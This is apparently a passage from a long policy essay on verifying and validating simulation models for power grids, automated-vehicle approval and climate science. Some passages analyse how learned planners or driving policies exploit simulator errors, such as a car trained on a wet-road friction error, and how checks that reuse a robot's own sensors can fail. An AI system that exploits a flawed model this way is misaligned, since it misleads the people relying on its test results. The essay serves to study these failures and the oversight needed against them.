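| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Down-droop gain | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Up-droop gain | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low-frequency threshold | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High-frequency threshold | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low-voltage threshold | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High-voltage threshold | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The down-droop gain controls how far a plant cuts its output when surplus power pushes the grid's frequency too high. North American grids run at 60 Hz, and plants ignore small deviations, responding only once the frequency passes a threshold. If the frequency is 0.3 Hz above the threshold, which is 0.5% of 60 Hz, a plant with a gain of 20 cuts its output by 20 × 0.5%, or 10% of its capacity. A 100 MW plant would cut 10 MW.

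Suppose the interconnection-wide model has a gain of 20 for this plant, but the equipment is set to 10. The plant then cuts its output by only 5 MW instead of the predicted 10 MW. If a hundred such plants have the same error, the grid will have 500 MW more surplus power than the simulation predicted. The voltage thresholds determine when a plant switches into a special mode to get through a voltage disturbance, and one of them matched even less often.

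NERC did not report how large the mismatches were, so a 30% match does not mean that the other 70% of plants would behave very differently from the model. NERC also relied on settings that owners entered on a worksheet, rather than measuring them itself. Some of the disagreement is probably clerical, since the down-droop gain that owners entered for their model matched their own model file only 69% of the time. However, even a clerical error of this kind shows that the owner could not give a reliable account of the plant.

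Many owners did not have the information. So few replied by the first deadline that NERC extended it by two months. Several large owners told NERC that even basic plant controller settings took a lot of time to find. Others relied entirely on the manufacturer or a consultant to fill in the worksheet. An owner can run a solar farm for years without needing to know its down-droop gain, and the people who set it may work for another company.

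### An alert without a penalty

In May 2025 NERC sent the industry its strongest kind of alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*. NERC urged owners to keep their settings on file, update the model whenever they changed the equipment, and get manufacturers' reports comparing the model with measurements. Transmission planners were to review the models of plants already operating.

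Companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and answer its questions by 18 August. They did not have to follow its recommendations, and NERC said in the alert that they would face no penalty if they didn't. When NERC asked transmission owners and planners when they would make the improvements, they could answer "No Plans to Update". NERC had earlier issued voluntary guidance and found that plant owners were not following it.

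Alerts are still useful because NERC can send one far sooner than it can write a standard, and the replies gave it the evidence in the table. But a company that ignored the advice could save money while other companies and their customers bore much of the risk.

### The standards approved in February 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had ordered mandatory standards in 2023. On 19 February 2026 it approved a package of five, in FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Three of them set out most of the duties to build and check models:

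| Standard | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-032-2 | Planning coordinators, with transmission planners | Set the requirements for modelling data |
| MOD-032-2 | Owners of generators and transmission lines, distribution companies and others | Supply the data, including data on inverter-based plants |
| MOD-026-2 | Owners of generators and transmission equipment | Give the transmission planner verified and validated models of their equipment |
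| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators | Compare the system model with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months |
| MOD-033-3 | Reliability coordinators and transmission operators | Supply the records of actual behaviour |

The comparison under MOD-033-3 covers the model's power flows under steady conditions and its response to a local event, such as a fault on a line. Planning coordinators, who each oversee planning for a region, have to do both parts within the 24 months.

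The package also defines verification and validation for all of NERC's standards. Verification means reviewing documents on a plant's design and settings to confirm that the model's structure and values represent the plant. Software engineers usually use the word for checking a program against its specification, but NERC uses it for checking a model against the equipment. Validation means comparing a simulation with measurements to assess "how closely a model's behavior matches the measured behavior". A wrong down-droop gain is a failure of verification in NERC's sense. The 1996 model failed validation because its behaviour did not match the grid's. The working group had already found mismatches of this kind, but the council had been slow to act on its advice.

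Verification depends on accurate documents. If a software update resets an inverter setting and nobody records the change, the model can match the documents and still be wrong. Validation can catch the error if an event occurs in which that setting matters.

### The dispute over older plants

MOD-026-2 also requires owners of inverter-based plants to supply an electromagnetic transient model. This model simulates the electrical waveform in much finer detail than the usual planning model, which can miss fast reactions inside an inverter. Older plants are exempt if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model.

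Six grid operators, including PJM and the Texas operator ERCOT, supported the standard but objected to the exemption for older plants. They argued that it moves the burden to transmission planners, who lack the owner's knowledge of the plant and access to it. They also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to maintain their models. A plant counts as older if it starts commercial operation before the standard takes effect, so the term can include plants that have not yet been built.

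NERC answered that the owner of an unsupported plant would have to work out its behaviour through costly tests that would deliberately stress the plant and might endanger the grid. A planner could use a generic model instead, with values from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC, noting that the owner has to document the lack of support and that new plants may still have to supply a validated model before they connect.

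FERC is probably right that testing every old plant would be excessive. But a generic model describes a typical plant, and NERC's comparison suggests that actual settings differ a good deal from what planners assume. Planners who rely on generic models should at least try several plausible sets of values, much as the TCV team varied the unknown properties of its simulated plasma.

### When the standards apply and who enforces them

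NERC is introducing the new rules in stages. According to *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026), it filed standards on the performance and monitoring of inverter-based plants in November 2024, and FERC had approved them all by July 2025. NERC filed the modelling standards a year after the first set, and FERC approved them in February. Each old modelling standard remains in force until its replacement takes effect under an implementation plan that FERC approved at the same time. NERC planned to file the last set, on planning and operational studies, by 4 November 2026.

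Once a standard applies, section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets NERC enforce it under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce it on its own. A plant owner who doesn't give a planner a required model can therefore face enforcement. FERC expects the rules to cover about 1,834 generator owners, including 491 with smaller inverter-based plants that NERC recently brought under its standards.

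The owner still supplies the evidence about its own plant, often with the manufacturer's help. The planner receives the model, and a planning coordinator compares the combined system model with real events. This division of roles is better than the one in 1996, when a voluntary council could approve a recommendation and then not act on it, but it means whoever finds an error in the system model may have to trace it through several companies before anyone can correct it.

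### Simulation after the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose too high. The high voltage triggered protection systems that disconnected power plants from the grid. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain and Portugal lost their last links with the rest of Europe's grid less than 90 seconds after the rapid voltage rise began.

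ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, but the panel also included members from the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. It found many interacting causes, chiefly weak voltage control.

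The panel used simulation mainly to find out what would have prevented the collapse. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the results showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that this holds "even with significantly higher inertia values". Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, and a government that believed them might have bought the wrong equipment.

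The quality of such simulations depends on knowing the plants' actual settings. The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) state that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A model that assumed every plant followed the rules would have shown those plants staying connected. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could barely monitor them, let alone model each one.

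The panel recommended that grid operators share dynamic models as part of a common effort to control surges. It also asked for a standard way to save a snapshot of the European grid model right after a major event, so that investigators in different countries can simulate the same starting conditions. It said companies should share their data without first negotiating the legal terms, which can delay an investigation. The panel has no power to enforce these recommendations.

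*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that the simulations operators run before an event, both for the next day and in real time, are useful only if the models are accurate and operators repeat the analysis in time. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions on the morning of the incident, and rapid switching can outpace software that runs every five or ten minutes. EPRI also observed that the published reports did not identify the Spanish control room's decision tools or describe how well they worked.

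The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review and supplied some of its data. Both had an interest in directing attention to the grid operator, because the investigators were also examining how generators had performed. EPRI worked from earlier reports on the blackout, including the panel's factual report of October 2025. EPRI's point about the control room is still fair, since an outsider can't judge a safety check without knowing that it took place.

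### Would a routine check catch what a planner finds?

These cases show errors in models, and in one case perhaps in the rules for running plants, but they do not show an AI exploiting a model. In 1996 a wet year had provided plenty of hydroelectric power in the north, while measures to protect migrating fish reduced generation on the lower Columbia. Nothing suggests that dispatch software chose the day's power flows because the model was wrong about them.

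But the 24-month comparison can miss important errors if a planner searches for unusual plans. Suppose the model gives the line from the dam a limit of 700 MW, the true safe limit is 650 MW, and a fault occurs about once a year while the line is carrying about 400 MW. The model may reproduce all of those faults well. But a planner that saves money with every extra megawatt will run the line at between 650 and 700 MW, where nobody has compared the model with the real grid.

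The western grid shows how long such a gap can last. Apart from a related failure in July 1996, Kosterev and colleagues knew of no growing surges on the lines between the Northwest and California since 1976, the last year with similarly good conditions for hydroelectric power. A comparison every 24 months would have checked the model about ten times in those two decades, but possibly never under the dangerous conditions.

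Verification does better here because it doesn't depend on which events occur. An engineer can find a wrong down-droop gain without waiting for a disturbance, before any planner uses it. But verification would not have found the motors missing from the 1996 model, because they belonged to millions of customers and no plant owner had a document that listed them.

For the rest, the validator would have to test the model under the conditions that the planner selects, as with a learned simulator. Grid engineers have some ways to do this without risking a blackout. BPA can briefly switch on a very large resistor, called a dynamic brake, and measure how the resulting surge dies away. Hauer and Dagle report that this test showed a healthy damping of 8.4% on the morning of the 1996 blackout. When a line failed at 2:52 that afternoon, the damping was 3.7%, below the 4% level that western engineers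 considered dangerous. The operators had no tool installed that could have shown them this at the time.

An operator could introduce a planner's unfamiliar schedule in steps, measure the damping at each step and stop if the damping falls faster than the model predicts. This takes time, so it would suit a new seasonal limit better than a schedule that changes every five minutes. A small test also reveals little about equipment that reacts only to a large disturbance, such as the voltage protection that disconnected plants in Spain, so someone has to check those settings plant by plant.

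Before the 1996 blackout, some utilities let their operators depart from the planners' instructions when small problems arose. Hauer and Dagle warned against restricting this freedom too much, because an operator's experience is a check on planning errors. The same applies if the planner is a learned system. An operator who thinks a flow is too high needs the authority to reduce it before a fault occurs, because in Spain operators had less than 90 seconds to act once the voltage went out of control.

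## Simulators used to approve automated vehicles

In the European Union, an authority has to approve the design of a driverless car before the manufacturer can put it on the market. Some of the evidence it reviews comes from simulators that the manufacturer built or chose. The United States does not require such approval for driving software, but developers there rely on simulators too. An unsafe car can do well in an inaccurate simulator, so an authority has to find out whether a good result is due to the car's safety or the simulator's errors.

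### Why developers test in simulation

Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving M million miles without a fatal crash would be exp(−M/100). That chance is 14% at 200 million miles, so having no fatal crashes over that distance would be fairly weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. The chance falls to 5% at 300 million miles.

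The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Its software presumably changed many times over those miles, so the latest version has driven only some of them. Minor crashes are more common than serious ones and so provide evidence sooner, but they show little about how a car would react to a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way.

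Engineers cannot stage events such as near-collisions on public roads, and they can stage only a few on a test track. In a simulator, they can repeat one near-collision thousands of times with small changes, and rerun the whole set after every software update.

The simplest way to test driving software in simulation is to replay a recorded drive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules, classes this as open-loop testing because the recorded traffic does not respond to the car. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the vehicle behind keeps coming and may drive through it in the simulation. Amazon's replayed sales histories have a similar weakness, because the recorded supplier delay stays the same even when a large order would have changed it. In closed-loop testing, the other road users do respond, so someone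 has to model how they would behave.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo built its newest simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates 3D scenes a user can move through. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that Waymo's own sensors produce. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.)

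According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from what their developer has recorded on the road. The videos Genie 3 learned from include things a robotaxi fleet may never have encountered, so the new simulator can show the car a tornado or an elephant. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, by moving the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or by making the car drive differently than it did in a recording. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage. However, a dashcam doesn't measure distance, so the model still has to infer the lidar data.

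Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive start to look broken when the car strays too far from its original route, because the cameras didn't record what was there. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing parts with plausible detail. This helps engineers try other routes, but it also removes the visible flaws that would show a reviewer where the recorded data ran out.

The announcement contains many demonstrations but no accuracy figures. It does not compare generated lidar data with real lidar data, or report how often the car makes the same decision in a generated scene as on the road. Waymo may well have measured both privately. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the learned model predicts how the car itself brakes and skids, or whether Waymo uses a conventional vehicle model for that. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and it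 has a more efficient version for them. Zhang and colleagues write that when Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes. Most dangerous moments in traffic are much shorter than that.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for such figures. Some, such as VBench, measure how good a generated video looks. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test whether the events in it make physical sense, and WorldArena tests whether a model is useful for training and testing robots. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A video of a car stopping smoothly on a wet road can look perfect even if the car stops ten metres too soon.

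Waymo says its cars master difficult situations in simulation before they meet them on the road, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also presents the new model as a training tool. But Waymo's announcement also calls the simulations a more rigorous safety benchmark, which implies that they are for testing as well. The announcement does not say whether the company keeps separate models for training and testing.

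### Training and testing in one model

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of using one model for both by describing a car skidding in the rain. The following example quantifies it with invented numbers.

A car that brakes at once from speed v stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. On a certain wet road μ is really 0.4, but the simulator behaves as if it were 0.6. Obstacles come into view 40 m ahead. During training the car earns points for short journeys and loses many points for collisions, so it learns to drive as fast as it can while still stopping within 36 m, which leaves a small margin. A second car learns in the same way in an accurate simulator.

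| Car | Speed it learns | Stopping distance in the flawed simulator | Stopping distance on the real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the flawed simulator | 74 km/h | 36 m | 54 m |
| Trained in an accurate simulator | 61 km/h | 24 m | 36 m |

On the real road, the first car hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h. If the manufacturer tests both cars in the flawed simulator, neither hits anything, and the first scores better because its journeys are shorter. The dangerous car therefore ranks above the safe one, and this kind of reversal makes a model exploitable.

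More testing makes this worse by adding false confidence. After a thousand simulated obstacles without a collision, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.3%, but only for a world where μ is 0.6. A million collision-free tests would lower that bound to 0.0003%, and the car would still hit the obstacle.

A real car might detect its wheels slipping and slow down, and an experienced engineer would probably question a speed of 74 km/h in heavy rain. A less familiar error, such as one in how lidar pulses scatter off spray from a lorry, would be harder to spot. A separate simulator for testing helps only if its builders took their friction values from a different source. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a similar case in robotics, where a safety system checks a robot's decisions using the robot's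 own camera, so if a pallet blocks the view, the check confirms the robot's mistake.

In this example, a single braking test on a wet track would show that the car stops 18 m farther on than the simulator predicted. But someone has to think of running that test and have the authority to insist on it.

### The credibility assessment in EU law

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift that limit for self-parking cars, which may travel at up to 30 km/h, but did not change the rules on simulators.

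Under those rules, a manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests as evidence must write a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The handbook is a credibility assessment, a documented case that the authority can trust the simulator for this purpose.

The manufacturer has to store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, describe what changed between versions and trace each result to the version it came from. If the simulator uses random numbers, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. For a generative model, that means keeping the old network and the random numbers used to generate each scene. If another company supplied part of the simulator, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts that part. A carmaker that built on a general video model would need to explain why it trusts a network that others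 trained, perhaps on videos the carmaker has never seen.

The manufacturer also has to show that the people who validate the simulator and those who use it have the right training. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer", which probably means that it may not overrule the manufacturer. Lawyers often write "substitute its judgment for that of" someone in this sense, and the previous sentence in the rules bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration. The wording is poor, however, and taken literally it forbids the authority to adopt the manufacturer's opinion as its own. If the authority may not overrule the manufacturer, it has little room to object that a simulation team is too inexperienced.

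To verify the simulator, the manufacturer looks for coding errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also has to vary the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the results most. In the wet-road example, lowering μ from 0.6 to 0.4 increases the stopping distance by half, so this step would show that friction needs careful measurement. A learned simulator may have no friction setting to vary. An engineer can request heavier rain and observe the result, but can't look up how the network models tyres.

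To validate a simulator, the manufacturer compares it with the real world on measures such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the car starts to brake. It can validate the simulated sensors, vehicle and surroundings separately or together. The rules set no numerical threshold. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, measures and tolerance, and has to justify the tolerance.

The hardest requirement is that the validation scenarios must show that the simulator will work equally well outside them. Developers most want simulators for events they can't record, such as tornadoes, so they have no fleet logs to compare those simulations with. Testing the parts separately helps to some extent. One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a tester could walk in such a costume in front of a real lidar on a track. That would check the simulated sensor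 data, but it wouldn't show how other drivers would react.

The handbook also has to cover uncertainty. The manufacturer estimates how unsure it is about the inputs and the model's structure, calculates the effect on the results, and adds safety margins if necessary. If it knew only that μ lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the stopping distance from 74 km/h would lie between 36 and 54 m, and the car would have to slow down enough to be safe at the lower friction. This protects well against uncertainty that the manufacturer admits, but a manufacturer that is confidently wrong about friction will calculate too small a margin.

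### What the approval authority can examine

The authority must assess the handbook. It may also audit the manufacturer and carry out physical tests to check the complete simulator. The rules on credibility don't explicitly allow it to run its own scenarios in the manufacturer's simulator, but it can ask for additional scenarios in the approval tests.

An approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority also has to conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, leaving out any that don't apply to the places and conditions in which the car will operate. In these tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h, and other vehicles cut in or brake hard. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other conditions, and the tests have to cover environmental influences, so it could ask for a wet track. These tests depend less on the manufacturer's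 model than any other part of the process does. But tests that an authority can witness in a few weeks can't include many of the rare events that made simulation necessary.

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and send the authority an annual report. The annual report must show, among other things, that the car's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before the launch. The manufacturer compiles the evidence, but authorities can ask for the data behind it and can withdraw an approval.

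### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global ones. There are two texts because countries have signed up to two different agreements.

One text is a global technical regulation, which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies as No. 26. It takes effect in a country when that country writes it into its own law. The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft becomes law six months later, in January 2027, unless more than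 a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

The global technical regulation requires a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; monitoring after launch; and a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft that the World Forum's working party approved in January applies the credibility checks to track and road tests as well as to simulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Track tests need checking too because a foam cyclist may look different from a real one to a radar. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, dated two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a learned simulator, this could be the most useful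 part of the documentation, if manufacturers complete it honestly.

### American practice

American manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, as Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains. The standards mostly concern the vehicle and assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes them, relies on investigations and recalls to deal with unsafe automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). State rules vary.

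NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the United States voted for the UN rules in June. The country is not a party to the 1958 agreement, so No. 185 will not apply there. NHTSA began work in March on performance requirements for automated driving systems. Until it finishes, the United States has no federal standard for the driving software, and so no federal equivalent of the simulation handbook. NHTSA is also studying how to verify and validate simulators, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* quotes a safety group's objection that the consortium must not replace binding federal rules.

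NHTSA does have some control, before deployment, over vehicles that do not meet existing standards. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox for two years from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and brakes. Zoox can deploy 2,500 vehicles. NHTSA uses authorisations to control where and how they operate, and it can change these authorisations as the technology develops.

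American regulators, though, mostly learn about a faulty simulator from its effects on the road. Developers have to report certain crashes, and between June and the end of 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and another 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up of reports under the current rules had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on anyone's simulator, but a regulator that relies on it would find out about the car in the wet-road example only after the collision. The European procedure is more likely to catch that car beforehand, provided that the authority uses its powers.

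### Checking a simulator that only its owner can run

Developers have a good argument for using their own simulators. Like the shuttle vendor's, these simulators contain details of the sensors that outsiders lack. An outside simulator with a generic lidar might fail a safe car because the simulated data differ from the real sensor's, or miss a fault that occurs only with the real sensor. Developers also have records of what their fleets have encountered.

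For the same reasons, an authority finds such a simulator very difficult to check. It would need the company's software, its computers and people who understand both, and much of this is a trade secret. An authority that only reads documents can't tell whether the manufacturer chose conditions that suit its car.

An approval authority could learn a good deal about a manufacturer's simulator without owning a copy, by testing its predictions. The manufacturer would first freeze the versions of the car's software and the simulator. The authority would then draw scenarios at random from an agreed range, and the manufacturer would simulate them and hand over the results, including where the car brakes and how close it comes to the obstacle. The authority would stage the same scenarios on a track only after receiving those results. If the simulator were wrong about 5% of the scenarios in the range,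 it would match all of sixty random track tests less than 5% of the time, so sixty matches would be decent evidence that its error rate is below 5%.

The authority should stage many scenarios on the track that the car passed in simulation. Developers take simulated failures to the track to find out whether the fault is real, but this can't reveal failures that the simulator missed. In the wet-road example, there would be no simulated failures to test.

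For events too dangerous to stage, evidence of a simulator's accuracy has to come from the road. After a real near miss, the manufacturer could run the approved version of the simulator from the conditions a few seconds earlier and check whether it predicts what happened. It should do this before adjusting the simulator, because a model can be adjusted to reproduce an event and still be wrong. After the 1996 blackout, two teams of engineers adjusted their models until each reproduced the event, but they still disagreed about the remedy.

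## Climate models and the economic planners that use them

Climate scientists cannot test their models against the climate of 2080, so they compare them with each other, with the weather records of the past 170 years and with older climates such as the last ice age. Some economists use a far simpler version of these models to calculate the best price for carbon emissions. The people who check the climate models and those who optimize against the simpler version mostly belong to different professions, and errors in the simpler version went uncorrected for years.

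### Shared experiments and tuning

Public research institutes and universities build most climate models. A model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, air, water and, in many models, carbon move between them. Each modelling centre makes its own design choices, so the models produce different results for the same question.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised common experiments for four decades to show how climate models differ. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. Every participating centre runs a core set of experiments under simple, standard conditions, such as a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, and can add experiments designed by specialist groups. The centres publish the output in a shared format, so critics can compare the models without asking permission.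 Critics cannot do this with Waymo's simulator or Amazon's replay of past sales.

Researchers compare the results of one set of experiments, which covers the period since 1850, with observations. This is a form of backtesting, but tuning weakens it. A box in a climate model may be 100 km wide, too large to represent individual clouds, so the model describes clouds with simplified formulas. Some of the numbers in these formulas, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, are uncertain. Modellers tune them within plausible limits until the model performs well. A report from a project hosted by DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, describes the usual order of work, in which the team freezes the code, does the final tuning and then starts the long simulations.

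Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) were unusually open about adjusting their model in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match With Instrumental Record Warming by Lowering Its Climate Sensitivity*. Their team in Hamburg adjusted the model's clouds to get a climate sensitivity of about 3°C, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. The choice was defensible, but it means the model's agreement with the temperature record can't count as a successful prediction.

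### CMIP7 in 2026

The seventh round, CMIP7, is under way. Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. A smaller set of experiments, the "assessment fast track", is meant to be ready for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In May, governments had not yet agreed on that report's publication date. CMIP asked centres to begin with the scenarios at the two extremes, one in which governments roll back current climate policies and one in which emissions fall as fast as seems plausible.

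The system for publishing the data was due to open on 11 May. It opened in early June, according to CMIP's (2026) updates to modelling centres. By mid-year the first output was arriving, including some from an Australian model, but CGIAR's *What's next* warned users not to use the raw files in their own work yet, because centres might still withdraw and replace them.

CMIP recommends that all centres use the same records of past greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and so on. This makes the models easier to compare, but one mistake can affect many of them. In February, CMIP reported an artificial jump between the ozone data for the pre-industrial climate and the data for the period after 1850. Someone outside the team that made the data had reported the problem publicly. Ozone levels in the corrected file were about 10% higher, and CMIP advised centres that use ozone data as an input to rerun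 their historical simulations if they could. In April, CMIP replaced emissions files for the two extreme scenarios because one version had set emissions from burning vegetation to zero.

These errors came to light because the files and the discussion were public. Before publishing, a centre has to document its model, get reviewers to accept the documentation and pass an automatic quality check. CMIP may remove data that fail, but the automatic check only covers whether the files follow the data standards. A new tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, compares a model's output with real observations, but its use is optional. A centre can therefore publish simulations that are too hot, as long as it meets the documentation and data standards. This is reasonable for research, where an odd model can be informative, but anyone who needs a forecast has to choose which models to use.

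### Public money for modelling centres

CMIP depends on governments continuing to pay for the models, and in the United States that funding became uncertain. In December 2025 the White House announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which leads the development of a widely used climate model, CESM. The National Science Foundation, which funds NCAR, then decided to transfer NCAR's supercomputer to another operator.

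NCAR's operator, the university consortium UCAR, sued in March. On 1 June a federal judge blocked the transfer of NCAR's supercomputer while the case continues (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). The judge found that the foundation had given no reason for its decision and had made it before the public consultation ended. By then UCAR had lost 24 staff, eight of them from the laboratory that works with the supercomputer. In August the Environmental Defense Fund sued separately, arguing that the administration has no authority to close the centre (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

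The administration also proposed, for the second year in a row, to abolish the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The office's Princeton laboratory, GFDL, builds climate models, and the first proposal would have closed it, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2025). Congress kept the research office that time. For 2027, a House committee would keep it again with 2% less money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Congress also gave NASA's Earth science division $2,153 million for 2026, more than twice the $1,033 million requested, according to the scientific society AGU (2026).

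The largest cuts had not happened by the autumn, but Congress had not settled the 2027 budget either. Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) describes the stopgap law Congress passed in September. Running a modelling centre on stopgap funding is hard because a new model takes years to build, and the people who understand the old one can leave in a month. Germany's centres had a milder problem with computing time. The DKRZ report projected that its CMIP7 project would use up its 2025 computing allowance before the end of the year and requested more.

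### Can a climate model be validated?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They used "verification" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is much stronger than establishing that its code meets a specification.

1. Natural systems are open. A mathematician can prove a theorem because the premises contain everything relevant. A model of groundwater or climate needs inputs that nobody has measured completely, and influences from outside the model can always change the result.
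2. More than one model can fit the same observations. If a model is correct, its predictions will match the data, but a match doesn't show that the model is correct. Two errors may cancel.

They accepted that successful predictions can support a model, but only ever partially. They thought models were most useful for challenging ideas and showing where more data are needed. They also disliked the word "validated" because they thought the public would hear it as a guarantee.

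In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, which depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the thing modelled. A model can be adequate despite known falsehoods, and a more realistic one can be inadequate if it takes too long to run or its user can't interpret it.

A climate model may be adequate for choosing the size of a storm drain even if its winds are wrong and its ocean is too cold. The heaviest daily rainfall increases by roughly 7% for each degree of warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour. If a town wants a drain that can cope with a climate one degree warmer than today's, and pipes come in sizes that differ by 20% in capacity, a model that predicts an increase of 5% or 10% instead of 7% will often lead the engineer to the same pipe.

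Oreskes and colleagues would point out that the engineer has no rainfall records from the warmer climate. A model that matches past storms may still be wrong about future ones, and two models that match past storms equally well may disagree about the future. Parker's standard still requires a claim about conditions nobody has observed, that the model is "adequate for a climate one degree warmer", but this claim is narrow enough to argue about. The engineer can look for evidence specifically about heavy rain, such as the physics of water vapour, the trend in rain gauge records, and whether models with different cloud formulas agree. If the town later wants to use the same model to decide when to build the drain, a reviewer can refuse until somebody shows that it is adequate for that purpose too.

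### The models that warmed too much

CMIP6, the previous round, soon provided such a case. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) calculated the sensitivity of 27 new models. Ten exceeded 4.5°C, then the top of the IPCC's likely range. The main cause was that low clouds outside the tropics thinned more with warming than in earlier models, so they reflected less sunlight.

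| Source | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| CMIP5 models, full range | 2.1–4.7°C |
| CMIP6 models, full range | 1.8–5.6°C |
| IPCC (2021), likely range | 2.5–4.0°C |
| IPCC (2021), very likely range | 2.0–5.0°C |
| IPCC (2021), best estimate | 3.0°C |

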